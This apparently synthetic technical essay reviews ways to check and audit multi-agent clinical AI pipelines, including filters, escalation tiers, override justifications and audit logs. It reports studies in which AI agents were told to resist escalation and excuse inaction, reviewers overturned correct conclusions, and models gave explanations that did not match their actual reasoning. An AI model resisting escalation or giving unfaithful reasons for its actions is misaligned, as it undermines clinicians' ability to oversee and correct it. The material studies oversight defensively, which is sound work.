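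Giving the flagged questions to a different model, without the draft, worked better, scoring 49.3% on BIRD and 61.4% on MuSiQue. Only part of the gain came from using stronger models. On the BIRD questions with wrong drafts, switching to gpt-4.1-mini recovered 17.4 points, while hiding the draft from gpt-4o-mini recovered 10.9, although the two models were about equally accurate when each worked alone. Two OpenAI models did about as well on these questions as two from other developers, so the replacement did not have to come from another company.

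A clinical developer should not count every lost answer equally, as the formula does. If losing a right answer were 20 times as harmful as keeping a wrong one, the BIRD threshold would rise from 66% to 97%. A filter should hide the message only from the downstream agent. If the detector flags the triage note "urgent, possible bleed" as unreliable, the note should stay in the patient's record and on the clinician's screen.

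### Why better upstream agents make filtering harder to justify

A detector's precision depends on how many wrong messages there are to find. Let w be the share of upstream messages that are wrong, s the share of wrong messages that the detector flags, and f the share of right messages that it flags by mistake. Then

P = ws/(ws + (1 − w)f)

On BIRD, the detector flagged 61% of the wrong drafts and 9% of the right ones. Its precision was 92% because 61% of all drafts were wrong. If a better upstream agent had been wrong only 10% of the time and the detection rates had stayed the same, the detector's precision would have been 44%. That is well below the 66% needed for filtering to help, so the filter would have lowered accuracy. At these rates, filtering improves accuracy only when more than about 21% of upstream messages are wrong.

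The same arithmetic explains most of the poor result on 2WikiMultihopQA. The detector was somewhat worse there, flagging 44% of wrong drafts and 12.5% of right ones. But if 61% of the drafts had been wrong, as on BIRD, its precision would still have been about 85%. The mistakes a better upstream agent still makes may also be subtler, which would lower s.

The gain and loss from hiding a message also depend on the downstream agent. Hiding a wrong message helps little if that agent could not have answered without it, which was usually the case for the 16 wrong drafts on 2WikiMultihopQA. If the agent has the full record and can reach the same conclusion alone, losing a correct message does little harm. Filtering therefore suits a pipeline with a weak upstream agent and a strong, well-informed downstream one. It is hard to justify for a triage agent that is right 90% of the time, unless the detector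 rarely flags correct messages.

### Independent answers before comparison

In this design, the downstream agent answers before it sees the upstream conclusion, and the orchestrator stores that answer. Ordinary code then compares the answer with the upstream conclusion. If they match, the case proceeds. Otherwise, the orchestrator can keep the safer conclusion, run another agent or ask a clinician.

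The comparison must happen outside the agent, because the agent may abandon a correct first answer after reading the upstream message. In the test with the Gemini detector, Gong and colleagues also had the receiver answer first and then review the message. The receiver scored 43.3% on BIRD, 55.8% on MuSiQue and 75.9% on 2WikiMultihopQA, none of which differed significantly from its score with the message hidden.

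A model's stored first answer is often more useful for flagging a possible error in a draft than for replacing the draft. Working alone, gpt-4o-mini correctly answered only 17 of the 92 BIRD questions with a wrong draft, so automatically preferring its first answer would have fixed few of the errors. But where its own wrong answer differed from the draft, the mismatch would still have shown that the question needed review.

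Sending disagreements to a clinician does not catch cases where both agents make the same mistake. Suppose the triage agent judges urgency correctly for 90% of patients and the diagnosis agent for 80%, and the only choices are "urgent" and "routine". If their errors are independent, they agree on the right answer for 72% of patients and on the wrong one for 2%, so 2.7% of the conclusions they agree on are wrong. They disagree about the other 26% of patients, whose cases go to a clinician.

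Now suppose that the diagnosis agent repeats every one of the triage agent's errors, perhaps because both read a medication list that omits warfarin. They agree correctly for 80% of patients and wrongly for 10%, and the remaining 10% go to a clinician. This means 11% of the agreed conclusions are wrong. If developers measure only how often the agents disagree, the second pair looks better than the first. To tell the two situations apart, they need to check a sample of the agreed cases against the right answers.

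Some steps also cannot be done independently. The diagnosis agent can judge urgency from the original record, but the medication-safety agent cannot assess a treatment plan until another agent has written one. For such steps, the agent can at least check the patient's conditions and medicines against the original record before reading the upstream agent's reasons for the plan.

### Confidence thresholds

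A confidence threshold lets an override take effect only if the downstream agent is confident enough in it. The break-even formula applies here too, with g as the benefit of a corrective override and l as the harm of a harmful one. Leaving aside overrides that replace one wrong answer with another, more than half of those accepted must be corrective to do more good than harm if g and l are equal. If l is 20 times g, the ratio used earlier for urgency, the share rises to about 95%.

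The reviewer described earlier overturned 45 right conclusions in 1,000 and corrected 30 wrong ones, for a net loss of 15. If a threshold blocked 35 of the harmful overrides and 10 of the corrective ones, the reviewer would overturn 10 right conclusions and correct 20 wrong ones, for a net gain of 10.

That improvement is possible only because the reviewer was more confident in its good overrides than in its bad ones. If its confidence were unrelated to whether an override was good, a threshold that blocked half the overrides would block about half of each kind. The net loss would shrink from 15 to between 7 and 8, and a stricter threshold would shrink it further, but only because the system would be closer to banning overrides altogether.

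A high confidence score can also measure the wrong thing. Kim and colleagues found that agents in Tiered Agentic Oversight, their three-tier system, were typically more confident when the system asked for human oversight than when it did not. Most scores above about 0.90 were in cases the system rated as high or critical risk. The agents were often confident that the patient was in danger, which is a good reason to involve a clinician. For an override, what matters is how sure the agent is that the earlier conclusion is wrong. For example, a diagnosis agent can be 95% sure that a patient has a headache disorder without having ruled out a bleed.

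### Repeated diagnoses and selective autonomy

Developers who distrust a model's stated confidence can ask it the same question several times and measure how consistent its answers are. A system with selective autonomy uses this kind of measure to decide some cases itself and leave the rest to clinicians. One diagnostic agent, which runs on a hospital's own computers, kept a case only when its repeated diagnoses agreed. On records from MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital data, it kept 49.4% of cases and was right in 98.9% of those.

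For every 1,000 such cases, the agent would decide 494 and get about five wrong, while clinicians would handle the other 506. The 98.9% accuracy applies only to the cases the agent decides, which are probably easier than average because the requirement selects cases in which the model's answer is stable.

Running a model repeatedly can expose errors that vary between attempts, but not errors it makes every time. If a patient's record omits warfarin, for example, the model may diagnose a tension headache on every attempt because each one relies on the same incomplete record. The model can also repeat an error if it has learned something false about a disease.

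Repeating the question more times can even raise the error rate among the cases that the system keeps. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 patients have a misleading record and the model always gets them wrong. For the other 970, it is right 90% of the time on each attempt, its errors are independent, and there are only two possible answers. With five attempts, it is consistently right for about 573 patients and consistently wrong for 30, so 5% of the kept cases are wrong. With ten attempts, the system sends more of the 970 to clinicians and keeps only about 338 correct answers, but it still keeps the same 30 errors, so the share rises to 8%.

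Running a different model, or giving one attempt a separately obtained medication history, would test for more possible causes of error. Even then, developers should audit some of the cases where the attempts agree, since no clinician would otherwise examine them before the system's diagnosis stands.

### Escalation in Tiered Agentic Oversight

In Tiered Agentic Oversight, an agent flags a case to signal that it should be escalated. Before the review begins, a recruiter agent reads the case and lists the kinds of expertise it needs, with a reason for each. A router then assigns the chosen experts to tiers, with at most three agents in the first, two in the second and one in the third. Most cases involved three or four agents.

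The team is then fixed, so the system cannot add a different specialist if a second-tier agent discovers a problem that calls for one. Nor can an agent escalate a case if the next tier is empty. A recruiter that classified the invented patient's case as a minor fall might leave out the neurologist the patient turned out to need.

The higher tiers could refuse an escalation, and often did. Kim and colleagues report that the second tier refused 15.0% of escalations from the first, and the third refused 29.9% of those from the second. To judge whether tiers should have this right, a developer would need to know how many of the refused escalations were justified, which these rates do not measure.

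A refusal has more serious consequences than the word "feedback" suggests. In the paper's text, the case returns to the lower tier, but in its pseudocode, a refusal ends the progress through the tiers and the final decision agent decides from the opinions already collected. That agent can still see the original alarm and could act on it. Even so, a later agent can weaken an earlier warning by refusing the case, which a one-way rule is meant to prevent. To guard against this, a developer could require the higher tier to assess every escalated case, or send refused escalations to a clinician.

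The higher tiers are not independent either, because their prompts include the lower tiers' opinions, so answer substitution can occur at each step. The final decision agent's prompt also includes a note that higher tiers often have more context and expertise, although the tiers may run on the same model. In Gong and colleagues' small three-layer pilot outside medicine, the last agent attributed its answer to the upstream message in 7 of 16 full runs.

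The first tier matters a lot because a case that no agent there flags is never escalated. When Kim and colleagues removed agents one tier at a time, the safety score fell most without the first tier and least without the third. Placing the most capable models in the first tier and weaker ones above worked almost as well as using the most capable models everywhere, while the opposite order was less safe. This result is useful to developers who might otherwise save money on triage and reserve their best model for disputes.

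In another test, Kim and colleagues told some agents to favour low-risk ratings, excuse inaction and resist escalation. Safety scores fell as the share of these agents rose, but stayed above those of two other multi-agent systems. Exchanges between tiers, which include the right to refuse, raised a safety score from 4.81 to 4.89 on a five-point scale. The test did not measure the effect of refusals separately from the rest of the exchange. The paper defines lower scores on this scale as safer, but its analysis treats higher scores as better.

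Two other figures are less certain and come from a summary of the paper by Kim and colleagues. The system reportedly absorbs "up to 24%" of individual agents' errors and overrules correct agents in less than 8.4% of cases. The summary does not define the denominators, so these figures may not equal c and h. If they do, later review would raise accuracy only while the share of right conclusions was below 0.24/(0.24 + 0.084), or 74%. The 24% is also the best result, so the typical share of errors absorbed would be lower.

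### A test with six physicians

Kim and colleagues asked six doctors to work through 20 triage scenarios. The doctors made their own decision on each scenario, then saw the system's recommendation with a flowchart of the agents' risk ratings and escalations. They rated the result and could comment on individual agents. The system was right in 8 of the 20 scenarios (40%) without the doctors' feedback and in 12 (60%) with it. The doctors alone averaged 51.8%.

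The doctors' feedback corrected four wrong answers and made no correct answers wrong, but eight answers stayed wrong. With only four changes, all improvements, an exact two-sided test gives p = 0.125, so chance remains a plausible explanation. A second attempt without feedback would have helped show how much of the gain came from the doctors' comments.

The doctors agreed moderately well on whether human oversight had been necessary, with a reliability of 0.61 for their average rating, where 1 is perfect. They agreed much less on whether the final recommendation was appropriate (0.26), and not at all on whether the system had dealt with the main safety risks (−0.10).

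"Accuracy" here may also mean how often a choice matches a specified value, such as fairness or risk aversion. Kim and colleagues used a triage benchmark elsewhere in the paper that tests for this. If they marked the 20 scenarios the same way, the rise from 40% to 60% shows closer agreement with those values and is only weak evidence about missed emergencies.

### Limits on revision rounds

A system can send an agent's output back for revision instead of accepting or rejecting it. CareGuardAI, a medical system that does this for a limited number of rounds, reduced the share of answers with safety violations from 19.7% to 2.8%.

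Limiting the number of revision rounds prevents endless loops and reduces safety only slightly if the check is good. Suppose 20% of drafts are unsafe, and the check catches 85% of those and never rejects a safe one. In the first round, 80% of cases pass with a safe draft, 3% pass with an unsafe one and 17% go back for revision. If each revision is as likely to be unsafe as the first draft, only about 0.5% of cases are still unresolved after three rounds.

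More rounds would clear those few cases, but they would not make the released answers safer. In every round, 3 of every 83 drafts that pass (3.6%) are unsafe. That share depends on what the check misses, so improving the check would help more than adding rounds. If the drafting agent repeats the same mistake each time, extra rounds add delay without resolving the case.

The system also needs a rule for what happens when it reaches the limit. The latest draft has just failed the check, so releasing it would defeat the purpose of checking. The case should go to a clinician instead, as it does under the acupuncture veto.

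### Workload, delay and remaining errors

The methods burden different parts of the system. The table compares those burdens rather than accuracy because the experiments used different tasks and models.

| Method | Extra computation | Delay | Cases for clinicians | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message filter | A detector call for each message | One call before the next agent starts | None by design | Wrong messages that pass, right ones that the filter hides |
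| Independent first answer | Possibly one extra answer per case | Small if the agents work in parallel | Unresolved disagreements | Errors that both agents share |
| Stated confidence | Almost none | Almost none | Blocked overrides, if a person reviews them | Confident errors |
| Repeated diagnoses | Several runs per case | Small if the runs are parallel | Every inconsistent case | Errors that recur in each run |
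| Tiered escalation | Several agents and their discussions | Grows with each tier | Cases that the tiers refer | Cases that no agent flags, alarms that a tier refuses |
| Revision loop | A check and a rewrite in each round | Grows up to the limit | Cases unresolved at the limit | Errors that the check misses |

Kim and colleagues' tiered system took 22.7 seconds on a sample triage case, compared with 2.1 seconds for a single model. It cost about 21 times as much, though still less than a third of a US cent. Its accuracy on the triage benchmark rose from about 57% with one agent to 68.6% with six, then declined slightly as more were added. Majority voting levelled off at about 62.8%. The tiered system's accuracy figures are somewhat inflated because they show the best arrangement found for each number of agents.

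A twenty-second delay matters little in most consultations, but the wait for a clinician can last hours. If a service handles 1,000 cases a day and refers every disagreement to clinicians, they would receive 260 cases a day at the disagreement rate in the example of two independent agents. With the agent that requires consistent diagnoses, they would receive 506. A message filter refers no cases to clinicians, so it doesn't lengthen the queue, but nobody reviews its mistakes.

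A disputed case should therefore keep the higher urgency until the clinician answers, as under the one-way rule. Otherwise, a patient with a bleed could wait for hours even though the system had correctly recorded the dispute.

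## What a justification for an override should contain and whether it helps

Unlike these methods, a structured justification requires a downstream agent to explain why the earlier conclusion was wrong. It is a record with fixed fields that the agent must complete to override the conclusion, and the orchestrator can check it before the override takes effect. The check could block bad overrides, and completing the record could lead the agent to propose fewer of them. Experiments outside medicine provide some support for the first effect, but there is almost no experimental support for the second.

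### A record for the patient on warfarin

Suppose the triage agent sets the invented patient's urgency to "now" at 14:10. At 14:50 a blood test gives an INR of 3.8, above her target range of 2 to 3 (INR measures how slowly blood clots). At 15:25 a radiologist reports her head scan. The diagnosis agent asks twice to lower the urgency, once before these results and once after.

| Field | Request at 14:30: rejected | Request at 15:40: accepted for review |
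|---|---|---|
| Conclusion challenged | Triage, 14:10: "now, possible bleed" | Triage, 14:10: "now, possible bleed" |
| Proposed replacement | "Routine" | "Today", with observation |
| Type of reason | Misread evidence | New evidence |
| Source data | Triage note N1: "alert, mild headache" | Scan report R7, 15:25: "No intracranial haemorrhage" |
| Evidence against the change | None | Warfarin (M2), INR 3.8 (L3), a bleed can appear later |
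| Harm if the change is wrong | Mild: a longer wait | Severe: a delayed bleed goes unnoticed |
| Confidence that the earlier conclusion no longer holds | 95% | 90% |
| Approval needed | None | Clinician |

The 14:30 request fails even though its quotation is accurate. The stated reason is that the triage agent misread something, but the only citation is to that agent's own note, not to an original entry that contradicts the note. The answer "None" under evidence against the change is wrong, because the medication list includes warfarin. The request also has no named approver, although only a clinician may lower the urgency.

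The 15:40 request passes, but the urgency stays at "now" until the clinician agrees. The clinician receives the scan result and the remaining risks together, which is more useful than learning only that two agents disagree.

Each type of reason for an override needs its own proof. If the agent claims new evidence, it must cite something that became available after the earlier conclusion. If it claims that evidence was misread, it must cite both the original entry and the statement that misreports it, such as a medication list with warfarin and a triage note that reads "no blood thinners". If it claims a rule conflict, it must name the rule and the facts that trigger it. An agent that only weighs the same facts differently has none of this proof, and its disagreement should go to a clinician, labeled as a different weighing of the same facts.

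A request to raise the urgency should take effect at once, with the record completed afterwards, because a faulty check could otherwise delay a warning.

### What code can verify

Ordinary code can check much of this record, but each check leaves a question that needs clinical judgement.

| Field | What code can verify | What a clinician must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Source | R7 exists and belongs to this patient | Whether this scan can answer the question |
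| Quoted value | The words or number match the source | Whether the quotation is fair in context |
| Time | R7 became available after 14:10 | Whether it outweighs what was already known |
| Evidence against | Warfarin and the INR appear in the field | Whether the agent gave them enough weight |
| Harm | The entry uses a permitted level | Whether the level is right |
| Approval | An authorised person has signed | Whether to agree |

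A program that checks a quotation by searching for a phrase could accept one with the opposite meaning, because the words "intracranial haemorrhage" also appear in a report that reads "No intracranial haemorrhage". Requiring the complete sentence prevents this error. The time check should use the moment a result became available, because a blood sample taken before triage can still provide new evidence if the laboratory reported the result after triage.

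In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, an audit of clinical AI, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave every item of evidence a random four-character code, which the systems had to cite. When systems received a patient's whole record but had to decide as if at an earlier point in the stay, 52.8% of their intermediate decisions cited a result from after that point. A program could detect this by using the codes to compare the times of results and decisions, without judging the medical reasoning. Such citations are less likely in live use, where future results are not in the record, but the same comparison would expose an agent that cited an old result as new.

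Several sources may also repeat one original statement. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that sources with a common origin should count as shared evidence, and that a change with large consequences should wait for verification if the origin is unknown. For example, if three agents repeat "no blood thinners" from one triage note, a justification that cites all three has only that note as evidence.

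Developers can also decide in advance which evidence may justify which change. In *PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026), a program holds these rules, records the result of each check and refuses any conclusion that the results do not support. The system was tested on 480 tasks with public records, such as deciding whether a software vulnerability report was ready for investigation. An agent that had only read the requirements reached unjustified conclusions in 26.7% of the tasks, and with PRIME there were none. As with the acupuncture veto, a result of zero mainly shows that the program enforced its own rules, and clinicians would find it much harder to write complete rules for a headache.

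### An evidence gate outside medicine

A general search found no study that used clinical cases to test the rule that an agent must justify an override before it takes effect, though one may exist. The closest experiment, in *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026), uses artificial planning tasks.

An upstream agent proposed one of seven options. Its task was to pick the best option that satisfied a fixed constraint. A reviewing agent saw the task and the proposal, and filled in a record with the relevant values and its own recommendation. Ali applied two rules to the same record. Under free override, any recommendation that a program could read replaced the proposal. Under the evidence gate, the recommendation replaced the proposal only if the program confirmed from the task data that the proposal broke the constraint and the recommendation satisfied it.

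The experiment had 96 tasks about policies for a group with conflicting preferences and 96 about packages of public projects. For each task, the reviewer assessed a correct proposal, one that broke the constraint, and one that satisfied the constraint but was not the best. The table shows what happened to 96 proposals of each kind under free override.

| Tasks and reviewer | Right proposals overturned | Second-best proposals changed to the best |
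|---|---|---|
| Policies, Qwen3-8B | 85 | 2 |
| Policies, Mistral-Small-24B | 85 | 6 |
| Projects, Qwen3-8B | 57 | 49 |
| Projects, Mistral-Small-24B | 39 | 84 |

The gate's rule guarantees that it prevents every change in both columns, because none of these proposals broke the constraint. The experiment shows how much each restriction matters. The gate also kept almost all the useful repairs of proposals that did break the constraint, losing 2 of 96 with Qwen on the project tasks and none in the other combinations.

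Whether the gate raises the number of best choices depends on the upstream agent. If A is the number of right proposals that free override spoils and B the number of second-best ones that it improves, then among proposals that satisfy the constraint the gate helps when the share of right ones is above

B/(A + B)

This threshold is 2.3% (2/87) for Qwen on the policy tasks, but 68.3% (84/123) for Mistral on the project tasks. A gate is therefore suitable when the upstream agent is good and the reviewer is careless.

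A follow-up on 48 of the policy tasks gave the reviewer an explicit choice to keep a proposal, replace it or escalate. Neither model escalated. Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals, but it also kept 19 of the 48 that broke the constraint. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals, even though every value it copied into its records was accurate. A program that checked only those values would have accepted all 48 replacements. The gate blocked them because it also tested whether the values showed a violation. Code can run that test for a listed drug prohibition, but it cannot decide whether a clear scan makes a delayed bleed unlikely enough.

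Adding another field did not reliably help either. When Ali also required the reviewer to enter the overall result of its recommended option, Qwen found the best option in 17 of 288 reviews, down from 23. Mistral found it in 34, up from 24, but the share of its choices that satisfied the constraint fell from 99.0% to 94.4%.

The gate accepted only one type of reason, a rule conflict, so the experiment does not show how well a check would work for overrides based on new or misread evidence. Because both rules used the same record from the same reviewer, the comparison measures the effect of checking a justification and cannot show whether writing one improves an agent's judgement.

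### ClinTraj: safe and unsafe routes to a right diagnosis

The best clinical evidence is about agents that receive reasons rather than agents that must give them. ClinTraj, an audit procedure by Chen and colleagues, replays a patient's care as a series of checkpoints. At each one, a system sees only the evidence available by then and its own earlier decisions, not the clinicians' assessments. It must then give a diagnosis, choose tests and treatment, and plan the patient's care.

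The 300 cases consisted of 96 cardiology admissions at a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 admissions from MIMIC-IV and 108 teaching cases from the ASCENT benchmark. Seven systems handled the hospital cases, including GPT-5.6 Sol and two multi-agent workflows. The other cases went to four systems that the researchers could run on their own computers.

The first audit examined whether a system that reached an acceptable final diagnosis had made safe decisions on the way. A language model given the documented diagnosis rated each decision for clinical validity and, separately, for potential harm from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). Each decision was given the harm rating of its most harmful element or omission, and counted as potentially harmful at 2 or above. These ratings reflect the foreseeable consequences of following the advice, which was not used in any patient's care.

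The automated judge was too severe. It rated 50.0% of decisions as potentially harmful, compared with 23.5% under the physicians' reference standard. Chen and colleagues therefore calibrated the results with 300 complete runs containing 1,372 decisions. Three annotators with clinical backgrounds rated every decision, and their median rating became the reference. When the ratings were far apart or an annotator disputed a critical action, one of three senior physicians decided the rating.

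The sample included extra runs that the judge had flagged, so each run received a weight, w, equal to the number of runs it represented. If physicians reviewed 10 of 40 similar runs, for instance, each had a weight of 4. Let E be 1 if the final diagnosis was acceptable and 0 otherwise, and let U be 1 if an earlier decision was potentially harmful. The calibrated rate is

sum of wEU / sum of wE

The corresponding rate for clinically unacceptable decisions uses the same formula.

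| Source | Acceptable diagnoses reached through a potentially harmful decision (95% interval) | Acceptable diagnoses reached through an unacceptable decision (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55.2% (42.9% to 66.9%) | 24.8% (16.3% to 36.5%) |
| MIMIC-IV | 76.2% (59.5% to 87.5%) | 51.0% (34.9% to 66.9%) |
| ASCENT | 39.6% (25.8% to 55.3%) | 24.3% (18.5% to 32.0%) |

The hospital figure is not directly comparable with the other two because it includes stronger systems. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of hospital cases, made a potentially harmful decision before reaching it in 35.2% of those cases. The most common failure the physicians identified in the hospital cases was omitting urgent actions (42.0%), followed by settling on a diagnosis too early (15.0%).

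In a separate pilot, ten clinicians rated the same 50 apparent errors, and their agreement on whether a decision was potentially harmful was barely above chance (Fleiss' kappa 0.16). Clinicians will similarly disagree about the harm level recorded for an override. An agent may wrongly enter "mild" and no check could prove the error, so developers should set a minimum harm level for each type of change, such as "severe" for lowering the urgency of a possible bleed.

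### Corrections that supplied the answer

The second audit restarted the system from the first serious error in a run and varied the feedback it received. One version received no feedback. Another received only a message that its decision had been rejected and that it should reconsider. A third received a structured correction with the problem, the right action, the clinical rationale and acceptable next steps. The researchers then followed each version for two more checkpoints. Clinicians rated 150 of these events, 50 from each source, without knowing which feedback the system had received.

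| Feedback | Original error resolved | New potentially harmful problem within two checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Bare rejection | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Structured correction | 73.6% | 30.2% |

A rejection without an explanation resolved hardly more errors than silence, which is a strong reason for any veto to include its grounds. The layout of the correction mattered much less than its content, since the same correction written as ordinary prose resolved 72.6% of the errors.

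For every 100 errors, a structured correction resolved about 49 more than a bare rejection, but about 10 more runs developed a new, unrelated problem (95% interval 2 to 19). Only 39.6% of the events with a structured correction ended with the error resolved, a defensible decision and no new potentially harmful problem within the two checkpoints.

Faulty corrections explain little of the new harm, since annotators judged that 9% of the corrections introduced a risk of their own. Chen and colleagues suspect that systems kept relying on a correction after the patient's situation had changed. Claims that the current evidence did not support made up 21% of the new problems after a structured correction and 13% after a bare rejection, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Systems could also keep relying on an accepted override for too long. If the patient on warfarin becomes drowsy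 at 21:00, the clear scan from 15:25 no longer justifies a lower urgency. The record should therefore list the events that would require the override to be reviewed.

The automated judge had selected all 150 events as errors, but only 84 were errors by the physicians' reference standard. In some of the others, the correction may have pushed the system away from an acceptable decision, much like a harmful override, in which case it did not resolve an error. In the 84 confirmed events, the structured correction's advantage in resolving errors was larger than in the full sample, at 54 points, and its excess of new problems was about the same, at 11.

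This audit does not test whether requiring an agent to justify its overrides improves them, because the correction supplied the answer. A model drafted the correction from the judge's description of the error, and the judge knew the patient's final diagnosis, which no agent in a live pipeline has. A direct test would run the same reviewing agent on the same cases with free override, with a written justification that nobody checks, and with a written justification that must pass a check. Comparing the rates of harmful and corrective overrides across the three conditions would separate the effect of writing a justification from the effect of checking it.

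### When the stated reason is not the real one

The main objection to requiring reasons is that a model's explanation may not match how it reached its conclusion. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that this mismatch is likely, because a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how it reached that answer. An agent that copied its conclusion from the triage note could then write a credible clinical argument for it.

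*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested whether six models' answers to 150 medical exam questions depended on the reasons they gave. Each model answered a question and named the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts. In one case, GPT-4o-mini cited a newborn's unusual facial features and heart defect, but only removing the heart defect changed its answer.

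The models did not necessarily invent the other 76.7%, because a conclusion can have more support than it needs. The patient on warfarin would need an urgent scan even without the drug, so deleting it from her record might not change the answer from "scan now". Warfarin would still be a good reason for the scan, and a clinician would want to see it.

The test can also err in the other direction, because a model whose answers vary between runs may change its answer by chance after a deletion. This could partly explain why the cited concepts appeared to matter more for wrong answers (39.8%) than for right ones (21.2%). Bolla and colleagues also report that pairs of models agreed on 81.2% of answers but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. This low overlap is less striking given that repeated runs of a single model overlapped by only 3% to 14%. None of the six models is among today's strongest,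 so the percentages may not hold for current systems.

Researchers still disagree about how much weight such explanations deserve. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that they help people predict what a model will do. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit models' explanations of their own answers, which would weaken the evidence on both sides.

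An override record can be useful even if this dispute remains unsettled. If the diagnosis agent cites scan report R7, a clinician can open the report and see whether it excludes a visible bleed. Whether the report supports the change doesn't depend on what caused the agent to propose it. The record should therefore include evidence that would justify the conclusion to someone else, and the agent's account of its own reasoning should be optional.

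Pointers also have a weakness, because an agent can cite only the accurate facts that favour its conclusion. An agent can also cite the right evidence and still follow a wrong answer, as receivers did in the handoff experiment by Gong and colleagues. The field for contrary evidence gives some protection, particularly if the agent does not control its contents. Whenever an agent asks to lower the urgency of a headache, the orchestrator could insert the patient's anticoagulants, recent injuries and abnormal clotting results, and require the agent to respond to each.

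### What structure improves

Producing an explanation in steps can make it better documented without making it more faithful. In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to explain another model's estimates of the risk of death in intensive care. They compared explanations produced by a single prompt with explanations produced in four steps: interpreting the data, applying guidelines, considering alternative explanations and writing the result. The comparison covers 14 patients for whom the researchers knew which factors had most influenced the estimate.

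| Measure | Single prompt | Four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Use of clinical guidelines, from 0 to 1 | 0.143 | 0.762 |
| Use of the patient's specific values, from 0 to 1 | 0.143 | 0.236 |
| Overlap with the three most influential factors, from 0 to 1 | 0.171 | 0.077 |
| Explanation points in the same direction as the estimate | 92.9% | 78.6% |

The overlap score divides the number of shared factors by the number of distinct factors across the two lists. If an explanation named three factors and one of them was among the three most influential, it would score 1/5, or 0.2. Both versions averaged below 0.2. The four-step version used guidelines far more, as expected given that one of its steps is for that purpose, but its explanations matched the factors that had driven the estimate less closely.

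The study had only 14 patients, so the difference in direction amounts to two cases, and it used automated measures instead of clinicians' ratings. The language model was explaining a separate model's estimate, so the study did not test how well an agent explains its own decision. It does show why a reviewer should not take references to guidelines as a sign that an explanation is faithful.

Links to sources produced a clearer improvement in *EGSE* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026). This system turns records of earlier chest X-ray cases into reusable procedures for a medical agent, and every instruction must link to the steps in those records that support it. The complete system accepted 48 procedures, and a separate language model found support in the original records for all 48. When Li and colleagues removed the requirement for links, the system accepted 39, of which only 13 (33.3%) had full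 support. Accuracy on the test questions was 77.7% with the requirement and 72.3% without it.

All 26 unsupported procedures had passed a practical test, in which the agent had to answer one or two cases correctly three times each while using the proposed library. So a procedure can work on a few cases even if the records it came from don't support it. A pipeline that accepted an override because similar overrides had turned out well could likewise accept one that lacked support.

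The 100% figure partly reflects the system's design, because the complete version had already discarded procedures that its own review found unsupported. Li and colleagues caution that their audit measures support in the source records, not clinical correctness. A procedure could repeat a mistake from an old case. The accuracy figures come from a single run of each version, and the experiment concerned general procedures rather than changes to one patient's conclusions. Even so, the experiment gives developers a better reason to require links than to require longer explanations.

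### Required reasons can become routine

Some hospital prescribing software already asks human clinicians to choose or type a reason when they override a drug alert. A reason such as "Has taken both drugs for two years, last INR in range" gives a pharmacist something to check, while "Benefit outweighs risk" could accompany almost any prescription. If the software accepts both, a busy clinician has little incentive to write the longer one, so every override can have a recorded reason even when most of the reasons are useless.

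Agents can fill in any text field fluently, so requiring a written reason would stop almost no overrides, and a high completion rate would not show whether the overrides were justified. Developers can test the check by submitting requests that clinicians know to be wrong, including some with accurate quotations, and counting how many pass. They can also look for reasons that recur in nearly the same words across different patients. If "symptoms mild, patient alert" accompanies hundreds of requests to lower the urgency, the reason has become a formality, and the check should no longer accept it without a source that shows how this patient differs from the others.

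## What an audit log must record and how it is used

An audit log must keep all override requests, including rejected ones, so that developers can find the same stock reason repeated across hundreds of them. It keeps the requests in time order and in a form that exposes later tampering. A reviewer should be able to tell from the log alone what information each agent had, what it concluded, and how a later conclusion replaced an earlier one.

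### Why a transcript is not enough

A transcript contains the agents' messages and tool calls. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that it shows what an agent did, but that the agent's explanation may omit the findings behind a particular decision. A transcript can also lack the context a reviewer needs to judge the agent fairly. Suppose the example patient's medication list did not include warfarin when the triage agent read it at 14:10, and a nurse added the drug at 14:20. A reviewer who compared the transcript with the current list would wrongly conclude that the agent had overlooked the warfarin.

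A clinical log should record crashes, timeouts and default values as separate events, because sometimes no agent wrote the final answer. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) searched the raw logs of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a general-purpose multi-agent system. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the orchestrator. In 25 of those, the surrounding program then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. People who had earlier labelled these runs blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25. Those agents may also have made mistakes, but the crash is missing from the labels.

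### What to record

The orchestrator should write an entry whenever new data arrive, a person acts, an agent produces an output or requests an override, or code accepts, rejects or alters something. It should also compare every new value with the old one and log any difference, to capture overrides that agents don't report. Code cannot recognise every contradiction in free text, so the log also needs the agents' full outputs.

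| Field | What it holds | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Data as seen | The exact entries and versions in the agent's input, including any summary | A later correction makes an old decision look careless |
| Model and prompt | Exact versions, settings and available tools | Nobody can tell whether an update changed the agent's behaviour |
| Output before and after | The full text and coded value on each side of the change | The overturned conclusion disappears |
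| Links | The earlier outputs that the agent received | Three copies of one mistake look like three opinions |
| Rule | The rule, its version and the result of the check | A faulty check looks like a permitted change |
| Justification | The completed override record, even if the check rejected it | Nobody can test whether the reasons were sound |
| Approval | The person, the time, the decision and what was on the screen | An approval may rest on a summary that left out the dispute |

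*TriAgent* (2026) describes a design that covers part of this list. The system handles emergency patients whose records are incomplete. Each time it runs a module, it adds a handoff record with eight fields: the module's name, its input, a summary of its reasoning, its output, its confidence, any caveats, a suggested next step and the time. When the system skips a module, it adds a standard placeholder, so a reviewer can distinguish a check that did not run from one whose record is missing.

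The eight fields omit the model version, the rule and the person who approved the result, and the design has no protection against tampering. The log also relies solely on the module's own reports for the reasoning summary and the confidence score.

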